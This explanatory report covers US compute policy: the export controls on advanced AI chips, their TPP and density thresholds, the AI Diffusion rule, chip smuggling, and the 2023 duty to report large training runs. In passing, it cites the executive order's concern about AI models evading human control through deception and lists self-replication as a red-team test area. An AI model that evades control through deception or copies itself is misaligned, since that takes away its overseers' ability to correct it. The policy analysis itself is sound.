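# Chip Controls Abroad and AI Oversight at Home in United States Compute Policy

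## Why governments control computing power for AI

Compute is the computing power that trains and runs artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Specialised chips in data centres supply most of it. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted by law which foreign buyers may obtain the most advanced of these chips. From October 2023 to January 2025, a presidential order required American developers to report their largest training runs to the government. Outward controls are rules that limit what foreign persons or countries may buy, receive or use. Domestic oversight consists of duties or reviews that apply to developers in the United States because of what they train or release.

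### Chips and training runs

An AI model is a large set of numbers, and training adjusts those numbers until the model predicts its data well. This takes an enormous amount of simple arithmetic, mostly multiplication and addition, much of which can be done at the same time. Ordinary processors are poorly suited to this work, but graphics processing units (GPUs), originally designed to render images, can do thousands of calculations in parallel. AI researchers began using them for training around 2010 to 2012.

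A training run is the computation that produces a model from data, and its size is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it takes. The 2023 American reporting duty began at 10^26 operations. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of a leading AI chip in 2023, would need 10^11 seconds, or more than 3,000 years, to complete a run of that size. Twenty thousand such chips at full speed would finish in about 58 days. Real runs take longer because chips must wait for one another's results. To reduce the waiting, developers pack the chips close together and connect them with very fast network links.

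The standard case for governing AI through compute is *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Sastry, Heim and colleagues from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and several universities. It cites data showing that the compute behind notable AI systems doubled about every six months over 13 years, growing some 350 million times. Better chips explain little of that growth, because the computing that a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years, and so grew less than a hundredfold over the same period. Most of the rest came from larger clusters of chips and larger budgets.

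Developers kept paying for more compute because the gains were predictable. Researchers have found "scaling laws", in which a model's prediction error falls by a roughly constant proportion each time compute grows by a given factor, provided the model and its data grow too. Ability at a particular task is harder to forecast than this overall error and can appear suddenly, so the amount of compute used in training is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

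Running one copy of a trained model (inference) takes far less compute than training it, perhaps a few dozen chips. With millions of users, however, inference uses more compute in total than training. Amazon's cloud division once estimated that inference made up 90 per cent of its workload.

### Four properties of compute

Besides compute, a developer needs data, algorithms and skilled people. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is the easiest of these for a government to control, because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable and because few firms make it. They rate each input, and the trained model that results, on all four properties:

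| | Detectability | Excludability | Quantifiability | Supply chain concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

These ratings are judgements, and the authors offer no measurement behind them. The reasons are concrete enough, though.

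The size of AI data centres makes them detectable. The paper describes an Amazon supercomputer with 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Each unit of eight chips draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the whole cluster needs more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling and networking, which is as much as tens of thousands of American households use. GovAI's plain-language summary, *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, adds that a developer cannot buy or use so many chips without attracting notice. However, an owner could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and a satellite image of a building does not show which models its tenants train. To learn that, a government needs reports from the data centre's operator or the developer.

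Computing power is excludable, which means that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, either by refusing to rent it out or by disconnecting it. A chip running one customer's work is also unavailable to another. Data and algorithms are harder to restrict because anyone who has downloaded a dataset or a paper can easily copy it. In the 1970s, for example, the American government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

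Compute is also easy to measure. A regulator can write a threshold in terms of a chip's speed, memory and connections. Talent has no comparable measure. Citation counts, for example, favour older researchers and vary by field.

The concentrated supply chain may matter most for export controls. In 2020 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had about 90 per cent of the contract market for chips at the 10-nanometre generation and below, with Samsung holding the rest. TSMC relies on lithography machines that only ASML of the Netherlands produces. Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for data-centre GPU design. A government with influence over three or four companies can therefore affect supply worldwide. New entrants cannot quickly replace these companies, because the most advanced lithography machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

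Sastry and colleagues argue that control over computing power lets a government see who is building which AI systems (visibility), influence who gets to build them (allocation), and respond when someone breaks a rule (enforcement). Chip export controls mainly affect allocation, while a reporting duty provides visibility. Sastry and colleagues also warn that careless versions of either could invade privacy, expose commercial secrets and concentrate power, and they advise governments not to regulate small-scale computing.

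Compute controls also become less effective over time. Better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with less compute, and *The Closing Window* (2026) gives estimates of the saving that range from 3 to 60 times a year. If a model needs 20,000 chips today, an equivalent model would need about 740 of the same chips in three years at the slow rate. At the fast rate it would need about six in two years, too few for inspectors to find. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that developers can improve a finished model by giving it more compute when it is used, or can train a smaller model to imitate a larger one. A count of the original training operations captures neither method. Some specialised models, such as those in biology, may also be dangerous without needing much compute. A compute threshold is therefore a reasonable way to find the most capable general-purpose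 models of the moment, but it may miss other dangerous models.

### Two rationales for control

A government can use the same lever for different purposes, and its purpose affects whom it should control.

The national-security case for controlling compute is that it keeps military and strategic advantage from rivals. Jake Sullivan, then National Security Advisor, set out the premise in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (16 September 2022). He named computing, including microelectronics and AI, as one of three families of technology that would matter most in the coming decade, and linked it to military modernisation. The first broad chip controls followed three weeks later. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2022), officials briefing the public on the controls took up Sullivan's aim to "maintain as large of a lead as possible". The official announcement, the Bureau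 of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), lists more specific concerns about China: weapons of mass destruction, faster military decisions, autonomous military systems and human rights abuses.

Under this rationale, the main concern is who receives the compute. A government would control the sale of chips to rivals, the machines that make chips, and probably rented access to chips in data centres elsewhere. It would have little reason to examine a training run by a trusted company at home, except to make sure that no rival steals the result. The rationale can even count against domestic rules, because a country can also extend its lead by speeding up its own industry, and anyone who thinks that regulation slows companies will want less of it.

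The safety rationale for controlling compute is that it can reduce large-scale harm from AI systems, whoever builds them. Its main American expression is President Biden's order of 30 October 2023, published in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 14110* (2023). The order's first principle is that "Artificial Intelligence must be safe and secure", and it calls for testing before companies put systems to use. It defines a class of powerful general-purpose models by the harm they could do, regardless of the developer's nationality. Examples of such harm include helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

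This rationale does not explain why governments should look at training, when most product regulation waits until a product is on the market. Sastry and colleagues give two reasons. A finished model can run on fairly few chips, and thieves or users can copy it, so regulators will not find every deployment. Even limited use may also do disproportionate damage, since a single design for a new pathogen could spread widely. They compare this to the way governments control the ingredients of chemical weapons.

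The safety rationale therefore applies to any developer near the frontier of AI capability. A government acting on it would require developers to report large training runs, test models before release and protect them against theft, and might also claim the power to stop a run. Because most of the companies with very large amounts of compute are in the United States, such rules there would first affect the country's own industry.

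The safety and security rationales overlap. The 2023 order counts national-security dangers among its safety concerns, and a model that can break into computer networks is a concern under both rationales. Someone concerned mainly with safety might also favour withholding chips from a foreign developer who seems likely to take less care. Restrictions on foreign access to chips therefore fit either rationale, and rules for domestic developers are better evidence of which one a government holds. Algorithmic progress probably weakens the safety case for a fixed compute threshold more than the security case for denying chips. As algorithms improve, an equally dangerous model takes less compute to train and can fall below the threshold. A country with more chips can use the better algorithms too, so it may keep its lead.

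### The bodies involved

The White House sets overall policy, largely through executive orders, which direct federal agencies in how to use their existing powers. A later president can cancel these orders at once. Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes the same administration's shift from its AI Action Plan of July 2025, which favoured removing regulatory barriers, to a more cautious order on AI security in June 2026.

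The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces most American export controls. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it control goods, software, technology and some activities of American persons for reasons of national security and foreign policy. BIS can issue general regulations or act against a particular party. It was also to run the 2023 reporting requirement under a different law, the Defense Production Act of 1950. This made one agency responsible for both the main outward controls and the main instrument of domestic oversight.

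Congress passes the statutes that BIS relies on, and in 2026 it took up chip exports directly. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported a move in July to add three measures aimed at China to the annual defence bill. Senate Democrats pressed Trump on chip exports when he met Xi Jinping in September, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). In December, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott endorsed the chip bills, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which cites Politico. Congress also has to decide whether the testing of AI models should stay voluntary, a choice the Congressional Research Service sets out in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

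The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the government's main point of contact with AI companies on testing. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), another part of the Commerce Department. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and, according to the EA Crux Project, was renamed in June 2025. Some newer NIST pages abbreviate the name as CAISSI. CAISI evaluates advanced models before release, but companies take part voluntarily, according to ExecutiveGov.

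Observers differ on how much the institute changed when it was renamed. Writing for an advocacy group in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie said its core mission would continue. The Congressional Research Service sees a wider shift in federal policy from AI safety towards AI security, meaning protection against threats such as cyberattacks. The focus areas NIST (2026) listed for the centre in March fit the second view better. They include the adoption of American AI, competition with China and protection from adversaries, and none mentions safety by name. Since June 2026 the National Security Agency, which specialises in signals intelligence and cybersecurity, has also had a role in federal review of frontier models.

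### The puzzle

The United States has had binding controls on chip exports since 2022, while its one mandatory federal reporting requirement for large domestic training runs lasted less than fifteen months. That contrast alone would fit a government that cares about rivals and little about safety, but both policies later shifted. Chip sales to China partly reopened in 2025 and 2026, and *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Washington still allows Nvidia's H200 processors into China case by case. Federal review of frontier models returned in 2026, mostly in voluntary form. The one compulsory measure was an export-control directive to the developer Anthropic, which the Deccan Chronicle reported, citing Reuters, in *US Orders Anthropic To Halt Foreign Access To Its Most Advanced AI* (2026). National security, safety and commercial interest could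 each account for part of this record. Officials may also simply have used whatever legal powers were available.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | BIS announces controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment for China | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| 17 October 2023 | BIS updates the chip controls | Sastry and colleagues |
| 30 October 2023 | President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 | Federal Register |
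| 20 January 2025 | President Trump revokes Executive Order 14110 | Congressional Research Service |
| June 2025 | The US AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI | EA Crux Project |
| July 2025 | The White House releases its AI Action Plan | Klare |
| 2 June 2026 | President Trump signs Executive Order 14409 | Congressional Research Service |
| 12 June 2026 | Anthropic receives an export-control directive | Deccan Chronicle |
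| July 2026 | Lawmakers move to add three chip measures to the defence bill | Chow |
| September 2026 | Presidents Trump and Xi meet | Roll Call |
| 3 December 2026 | Senator Scott's support for the chip bills becomes public | Political Wire |

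## How export controls restrict foreign access to AI chips

The chip controls are based on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers goods and technology with both civilian and military uses, known as "dual-use" items. Under the act, the Commerce Department keeps a list of controlled items, issues licences and has sole responsibility for investigating violations, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO) in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026).

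The Export Control Reform Act serves economic aims as well as security. It treats American leadership in technology and manufacturing as part of national security, a point the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cites in its chip rules. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021) describes balancing security and export competitiveness as a decades-old problem. Officials can cite the act's aims to defend a looser control as easily as a tighter one.

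### From the control list to a licence

An exporter first classifies the product. The Commerce Control List gives each type of controlled item a code, and the code for advanced AI chips is 3A090. The exporter then checks the destination, because most controls apply only to certain groups of countries. China is in group D:5, the countries under an American arms embargo. The exporter also checks the buyer and the intended use. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that need a licence even for items others can buy freely, and some rules apply to particular uses, such as building a supercomputer in China.

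The law covers more than shipments from the United States. An owner may need a licence to resell a chip from one foreign country to another, or to pass it to a new user in the same country. Under the foreign direct product rule, BIS also controls certain goods that foreign factories make with American technology. Without that rule, the chip controls would have a large gap, because TSMC makes Nvidia's main AI chips in Taiwan.

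Releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. A company may therefore need a licence before it shows controlled designs to a foreign engineer in its California office. In October 2023 BIS asked for public comment on how this principle should apply to advanced chips, according to its summary of that month's rules.

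If no exception applies, the exporter files an application online. BIS estimates that the form takes 29.7 minutes to complete, but the review takes much longer. The Departments of Defense, State and Energy can all examine the application. Disagreements go to more senior committees and, in principle, to the President. A 1995 executive order allows 90 days for the whole process.

The outcome of a licence application depends heavily on the review policy. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse the licence unless the applicant can show a strong reason to grant it. Under case-by-case review, they weigh each sale on its facts. BIS can open or close a market by changing this policy without changing the control list. It changed the policy for some advanced chips in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

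Wilful violators face up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million per violation. BIS can also impose civil fines without a criminal trial. The act sets these at $300,000, a figure that rises with inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Losing its export privileges may harm a company that depends on foreign trade more than any of these penalties.

### Rules without notice, and letters to single companies

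Most federal agencies must publish a proposed regulation and consider public comments before adopting it. The U.S. Code exempts export controls from this procedure and from most judicial review. BIS therefore tends to issue "interim final rules", which take effect first and receive comments afterwards.

Some companies complained that the first chip controls, issued in October 2022, were too complex and came with too little consultation. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defended its approach in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the October 2023 chip rule, arguing that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire chipmaking equipment and stockpile supercomputer parts. BIS did revise the controls after receiving 43 comments on 78 topics, and it simplified the calculation that exporters must make.

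The same freedom lets BIS relax a control quickly. On 30 September 2025 it extended Entity List restrictions to affiliates of listed organisations. It suspended the change less than six weeks later. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) then prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027, again without prior public comment.

An even faster tool is the is-informed letter, which BIS uses to impose a licence requirement on a named company immediately, without publishing a rule. Nvidia told investors that it had received such a notice in August 2022, covering sales of its A100 and H100 chips to China and Russia. The public rule followed six weeks later. In April 2025 BIS again acted directly on Nvidia, requiring a licence for the H20 chip, and the export-control directive of June 2026 to Anthropic also applied to a single company. The domestic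 reporting requirement had no comparably fast procedure, and BIS published its detailed version only as a proposal. This difference gives some support to the view that officials used whatever powers were available. However, it explains the speed of the chip controls better than their purpose, because BIS still had to decide what to use the fast procedure for.

### The chip tests of 2022 and 2023

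The October 2022 rule controlled a chip only if its processing score reached 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The rule also restricted chipmaking equipment, supercomputers and American help for advanced Chinese chip factories. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which kept the arithmetic speed of the A100 and H100 but exchanged data with other chips more slowly.

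In October 2023 BIS removed the link-speed condition, and with it the exemption for those two chips. Covington's *U.S. Expands October 7, 2022 Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2023) describes the change as part of a wider expansion of the controls. Since then the main measure has been total processing performance (TPP), which the rule defines as:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

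MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second, that a chip can perform at its theoretical peak. The formula doubles this number because the industry counts each step as two operations. Bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers being multiplied. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, so multiplying by the length puts different formats on one scale. For example, BIS describes a chip that performs 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, or 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. Either figure gives a TPP of 4,800. If a chip's formats give different scores, the highest one counts. Exporters must ignore "sparsity", a technique that skips zeros and often doubles the speed listed on a chip's data sheet.

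A threshold based on TPP alone would leave a simple way around it. A buyer could take several smaller chips, each below the limit, and connect them. *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment* explains that the 2023 rule aimed to stop smaller chips from matching a restricted chip in combination. BIS did this with a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. Only the area made with modern, non-planar transistors counts. A chip comes under control if it meets any row of this table:

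| Category | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

The rule exempts chips with a total processing performance below 4,800 if their makers neither design nor market them for data centres, so it doesn't cover most gaming chips. Sellers of data-centre chips in the lower category, 3A090.b, can use an exception that requires them to notify the Bureau of Industry and Security before shipping to China.

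Applied to three Nvidia chips, with the speeds and areas commonly reported for them, the formula gives these results:

| Chip | Trillion 16-bit operations per second | TPP | Area (mm²) | Performance density | Status under the 2023 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | Controlled (3A090.a) |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 814 | 19.4 | Controlled (3A090.a) |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | Below every threshold |

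The A100 exceeds the main limit by only 4 per cent, while the H100 has more than three times the permitted score. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market after the 2023 rule, and its specifications fall just within the limits. Another 32 points of TPP would have brought it to 2,400 and into the lower category. The H20 also stays below the density limit because its area is large for its performance. A chip with the same TPP and an area of 740 square millimetres or less would have a density of at least 3.2, and so would need a licence or an exception.

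TPP also leaves out memory. The H20 has about 15 per cent of the H100's TPP, but it can move data to and from memory slightly faster. When a trained model generates text, the chip often spends more time waiting for data than doing arithmetic. The H20 was therefore much weaker than the H100 for training but competitive for running models.

The 2023 rule also extended the licence requirement from China and Macau to several dozen other countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam, through which chips might reach China. BIS applied a presumption of approval to applications for most of these destinations. It applied a presumption of denial for sales to China and the other embargoed countries, and for sales to companies with headquarters or a parent in those countries, even if the data centre was elsewhere.

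### Memory and chip foundries

Two later rules targeted China's ability to make its own AI chips. In December 2024 BIS placed export controls on high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside an AI processor and feed it data. Chinese designers such as Huawei needed this memory, which came mostly from South Korean manufacturers. The controls covered memory sold separately, so they did not stop sales of the H20, which came with its memory attached.

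The foundry due-diligence rule of January 2025 followed the discovery that TSMC, a contract chip manufacturer (or foundry), had made components for another customer that ended up in Huawei AI processors. The rule moved the burden of proof from the government to foundries, which must now presume that an advanced logic chip belongs in category 3A090.a and is for data centres. A foundry can overcome this presumption if BIS has approved the chip's designer, or if a trusted packaging company confirms that the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. In November 2026 BIS narrowed the ways to overcome the presumption, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

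### The AI Diffusion rule

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS released the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as an interim final rule. It required a licence for chip sales to every country, with exceptions, whereas earlier rules had named the countries that could not freely buy chips. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it.

The rule divided the world into three tiers. The United States and 18 close partners, including Japan, Britain, Germany and Taiwan, could buy chips with few limits. Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, including China and Russia, remained under a presumption that export licenses would be denied. All other countries fell into the middle tier, which capped how much compute each could import.

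BIS set the limits in TPP, according to its published questions and answers. Each middle-tier country had a basic allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s. Small orders of up to 26.9 million TPP a year per buyer, or 1,700 H100s, did not count against it. A company could also apply to become a "national validated end user". If it met security standards, it could install up to about 320,000 H100 equivalents in one country by the end of 2027. India, Brazil, Poland and Israel were all in the middle tier, so the caps affected friendly countries as well as likely smuggling routes.

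American cloud companies could avoid the country caps by becoming "universal validated end users". To qualify, they had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States and at least three quarters in top-tier countries, with no more than 7 per cent in any one middle-tier country. They also had to meet standards for physical security, cybersecurity and staff. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* counts such security requirements among the rule's main additions. Beyond keeping chips from China, the percentages would have kept most of the world's leading data centres in the United States and its closest allies.

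The rule was also the first to control AI models. Its new code, 4E091, covered the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more. A developer would have needed a licence to send such weights abroad, with exceptions for companies from the top tier. According to GAO, cloud providers would have had to treat certain training of controlled models as a warning sign and check whether the resulting weights could go to the customer's country without a licence.

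The Diffusion rule's control on model weights did not apply to weights that a developer had published, or to closed models less powerful than the best published one. These exemptions make sense if the aim is to protect an advantage, since a model that everyone has gives no one an advantage, but they make less sense as a safety measure, because a dangerous open model would be available to more people than a closed one. The control used the same threshold as the domestic reporting requirement, but the rule did not limit what an American company could train or release at home.

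### Withdrawal and formal repeal

Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) predicted that the concerns behind the rule would continue to motivate Trump administration officials, and advised companies to prepare. But on 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance date, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and had told its officials not to enforce it. The department called the previous policy "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and promised a replacement.

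The rule remained in the Code of Federal Regulations after the announcement, as Commerce acknowledged to GAO in January 2026. The department sent a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February and withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). In May, responding to a request from Senator Elizabeth Warren, GAO found that the decision not to enforce was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress before it took effect. Commerce had argued that the decision was only a first step towards repeal, but GAO disagreed because the instruction to staff was definite and removed companies' obligations in practice.

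On 19 November 2026, an interim final rule formally repealed most of the Diffusion rule, including the control on model weights. It kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips and one exception for chip manufacturing. The control on closed model weights had been in American regulations for 22 months, and BIS had never enforced it.

The long gap mattered most for rented computing, because the Diffusion rule would have made cloud providers check some of their customers. After the rule's withdrawal, BIS relied on guidance, described in Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), in which it warned exporters that they might need a licence if they knew a buyer would use chips to train models for certain military or weapons purposes. The National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* notes that the guidance put the duty to investigate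 on chip sellers, whereas the abandoned rule would have put some of it on cloud companies.

Under the November 2026 rule, exporters need a licence if they know that chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies from China or another embargoed country. That is equivalent to about 760 H100s, and linked data centres count together. The rule also requires licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, though American companies operating there can avoid this requirement. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to prevent Chinese customers and others from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipments. The rule is narrower than the Diffusion rule, but the controls now cover Chinese companies' use of chips as well as the delivery of chips to them.

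### Smuggling and enforcement

Smugglers had gotten a substantial number of AI chips past the controls by the end of 2025, though nobody knows exactly how many. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because smugglers don't disclose their shipments, so the estimate depends on press reports and assumptions about how many shipments go unnoticed.

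Prosecutors have found much smaller amounts. In November 2025 the Justice Department charged four people over a scheme that allegedly sent 400 A100s to China. The next month it announced Operation Gatekeeper, a case against a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million in H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Investigators seized more than $50 million in chips and cash. At roughly $30,000 a chip, $160 million represents about 5,000 chips, less than 4 per cent of the central estimate for 2024. The periods overlap only in part, but even on a generous reading, most smuggled chips probably got through.

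Chinese companies could sometimes use American chips without smuggling them, by buying remote access. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, reports that Megaspeed, a data-centre company with an office in Singapore, is suspected of selling such access to Chinese firms. The legality of these arrangements before November 2026 is disputed, and Morrison Foerster calls the government's account of it "contestable". The new rule gives existing data centres 90 days to obtain a licence if they want to continue.

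## What the 2023 reporting requirement asked of American developers

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 less than two weeks after BIS tightened the chip controls in October 2023. Most of the order gave instructions to federal agencies, but Section 4.2 also required private companies to send the government information about their most powerful models and largest data centres. The Commerce Department had 90 days to put this requirement into effect.

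### Who had to report, and what

Section 4.2 applied to companies developing "dual-use foundation models", the order's name for general-purpose models that could do serious harm, and to companies "demonstrating an intent to develop" them. A model was covered even if safeguards kept users from its dangerous abilities.

According to the Federal Register, a developer had to report its current and planned training, including how it protected the process from sophisticated attackers. It had to state who owned and held the model's weights, and how it kept them secure. It also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for ways to make a system fail or do harm, and describe what it had done about the problems the tests found.

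NIST was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, developers had to report any tests they had already run in four areas: helping non-state groups obtain biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, using software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. Under this wording, a company that had done no testing had no results to report. *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (Chilson, 2024) quotes a letter in which twenty state attorneys general read the section more broadly, as requiring the tests themselves.

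Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power. Section 4.2 also called for rules on foreign customers of American cloud companies, under a separate emergency law.

The Secretary of Commerce was to define which models and clusters counted, and to update the definitions regularly. Until then, the order set these thresholds:

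| Subject of the report | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Any model | More than 10^26 operations in training |
| A model trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations in training |
| A computing cluster | 10^20 operations per second at theoretical peak, in one data centre, with links faster than 100 gigabits a second |

### The thresholds in chips

The time a training run needs to reach 10^26 operations depends on the number of chips, their speed and their utilisation, which is the share of the theoretical speed that they achieve in practice:

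time = 10^26 ÷ (number of chips × speed × utilisation)

Nvidia's H100 performs about 9.9 × 10^14 16-bit operations a second at its peak. At 40 per cent utilisation, 16,000 of them perform about 6.3 × 10^18 operations a second. They would need 1.58 × 10^7 seconds, or six months, to reach the threshold. Larger clusters get there sooner:

| H100 chips | Peak operations per second | Days to reach 10^26 | Cluster itself reportable? |
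|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 1.6 × 10^19 | 183 | No |
| 50,000 | 5.0 × 10^19 | 58 | No |
| 101,000 | 1.0 × 10^20 | 29 | Yes |

The cluster threshold was much harder to reach than the model threshold. A company with 16,000 H100s had only 16 per cent of the computing power needed to make its data centre reportable. If it planned to stop training after five months, it would not have had to report the model either.

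The order did not specify whether to count the extra speed from skipping zeros (sparsity), which the chip rules exclude from TPP. Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order* lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion operations a second, which matches Nvidia's figure with sparsity. At that speed, about 50,500 chips would have reached the cluster threshold.

The biological threshold was a thousand times lower than the general one. A hundred H100s could reach it in about a month, so it could have applied to a university laboratory or a small company. It also did not fit well with the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model, which required broad training data and at least tens of billions of parameters. A small model trained only on protein sequences seems unlikely to meet that definition, although Morrison Foerster assumed that any model above a threshold would.

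### Why 10^26, and how many models passed it

The main practical advantage of a compute threshold is that developers can apply it before training starts. They have to budget for chips and time in advance, but they learn what a model can do only during or after training. A high threshold also exempts almost all other developers from reporting.

The government set the threshold above the compute used to train the models of the time. An official told a briefing that current models would fall below it and the next generation would probably exceed it, according to a *Time* report cited by Morrison Foerster. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, took 3.14 × 10^23 operations to train, about 1/318 of the threshold. In September 2024, BIS still found that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use".

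By public estimates, no model released before the repeal in January 2025 had clearly crossed the 10^26 threshold, and xAI's Grok 3, released the following month, was probably the first. There is no current official count of models above the threshold, because the repeal ended the reporting requirement that could have produced one, and developers rarely publish their training compute. Most new frontier models probably exceed the threshold now. If training compute kept doubling every six months, as it had in the data that Sastry and colleagues cite, a developer at half the threshold in September 2024 would have reached about eleven times the threshold by December 2026.

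This growth is a problem for any fixed threshold. BIS expected more companies to cross the threshold over time, and noted that updating it might limit how many had to report. Raising it makes sense if the aim is to watch the few most advanced developers. It makes less sense if 10^26 operations marks a level of danger, because a model trained with that much compute does not become safer when larger ones appear. Better algorithms would, if anything, make such a model more capable.

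Morrison Foerster also predicted that some companies would build models just below the threshold, as Nvidia had done with its chips for China. The comparison is imperfect because Nvidia stood to lose a large market if its chips exceeded the limit, while a developer above 10^26 faced only a reporting duty. Few companies would accept a weaker model to avoid reporting, unless they were very worried about sharing secrets with the government. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, Omaar (2024) objected to computing thresholds. Still, an imprecise threshold does less damage when it triggers questions than when it triggers a ban, since the developer of a harmless model only has to spend some staff time answering them.

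### The first survey and the September 2024 proposal

On 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. Akin Gump's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024) describes Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo's announcement of the survey, which was to cover large training runs and safety testing. The White House said the requirement compelled developers to report "vital information, especially AI safety test results". By September, Commerce had received initial responses from major developers and computing providers, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*. The answers are confidential, so outsiders cannot judge how much the government learned.

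On 9 September 2024 BIS proposed to turn this single survey, which it now called a pilot, into regular reporting. Under the proposed rule, a company would email BIS every quarter if it was conducting a training run above 10^26 operations or acquiring a large cluster, or planned to do so within six months. BIS would then send detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. It would have 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven to respond to follow-up questions. A company with nothing new to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop.

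The reporting requirement would have covered American citizens and permanent residents, organisations formed under American law, their foreign branches, and anyone in the United States. Universities counted as companies. BIS set biological models aside for a separate survey.

The proposal kept the cluster threshold at 10^20 operations a second but changed the rest of the definition. The machines no longer had to be in one data centre, so a company could not avoid reporting by spreading a cluster across several buildings. BIS also excluded sparsity from the count, which settled the threshold at about 101,000 H100s, and raised the minimum link speed from 100 to 300 gigabits a second. Nvidia's A100 systems typically used links of 200 gigabits a second and its H100 systems used 400, so the higher minimum would have left out many older clusters.

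The proposed rule also changed how developers would count training compute. The order had applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, while the proposal applied to training runs above that threshold. BIS defined training to include initial training and fine-tuning, but left unclear whether developers should add together the compute used in separate stages. This ambiguity could have become important as developers put more compute into the later stages.

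BIS estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. It put the total burden at 5,000 hours a year and gave no dollar figure. If 15 companies shared that equally, each would spend about 333 hours, or roughly eight weeks of one employee's time. Even at $200 an hour, the total would be $1 million a year. By comparison, 16,000 H100s cost about $480 million at roughly $30,000 a chip.

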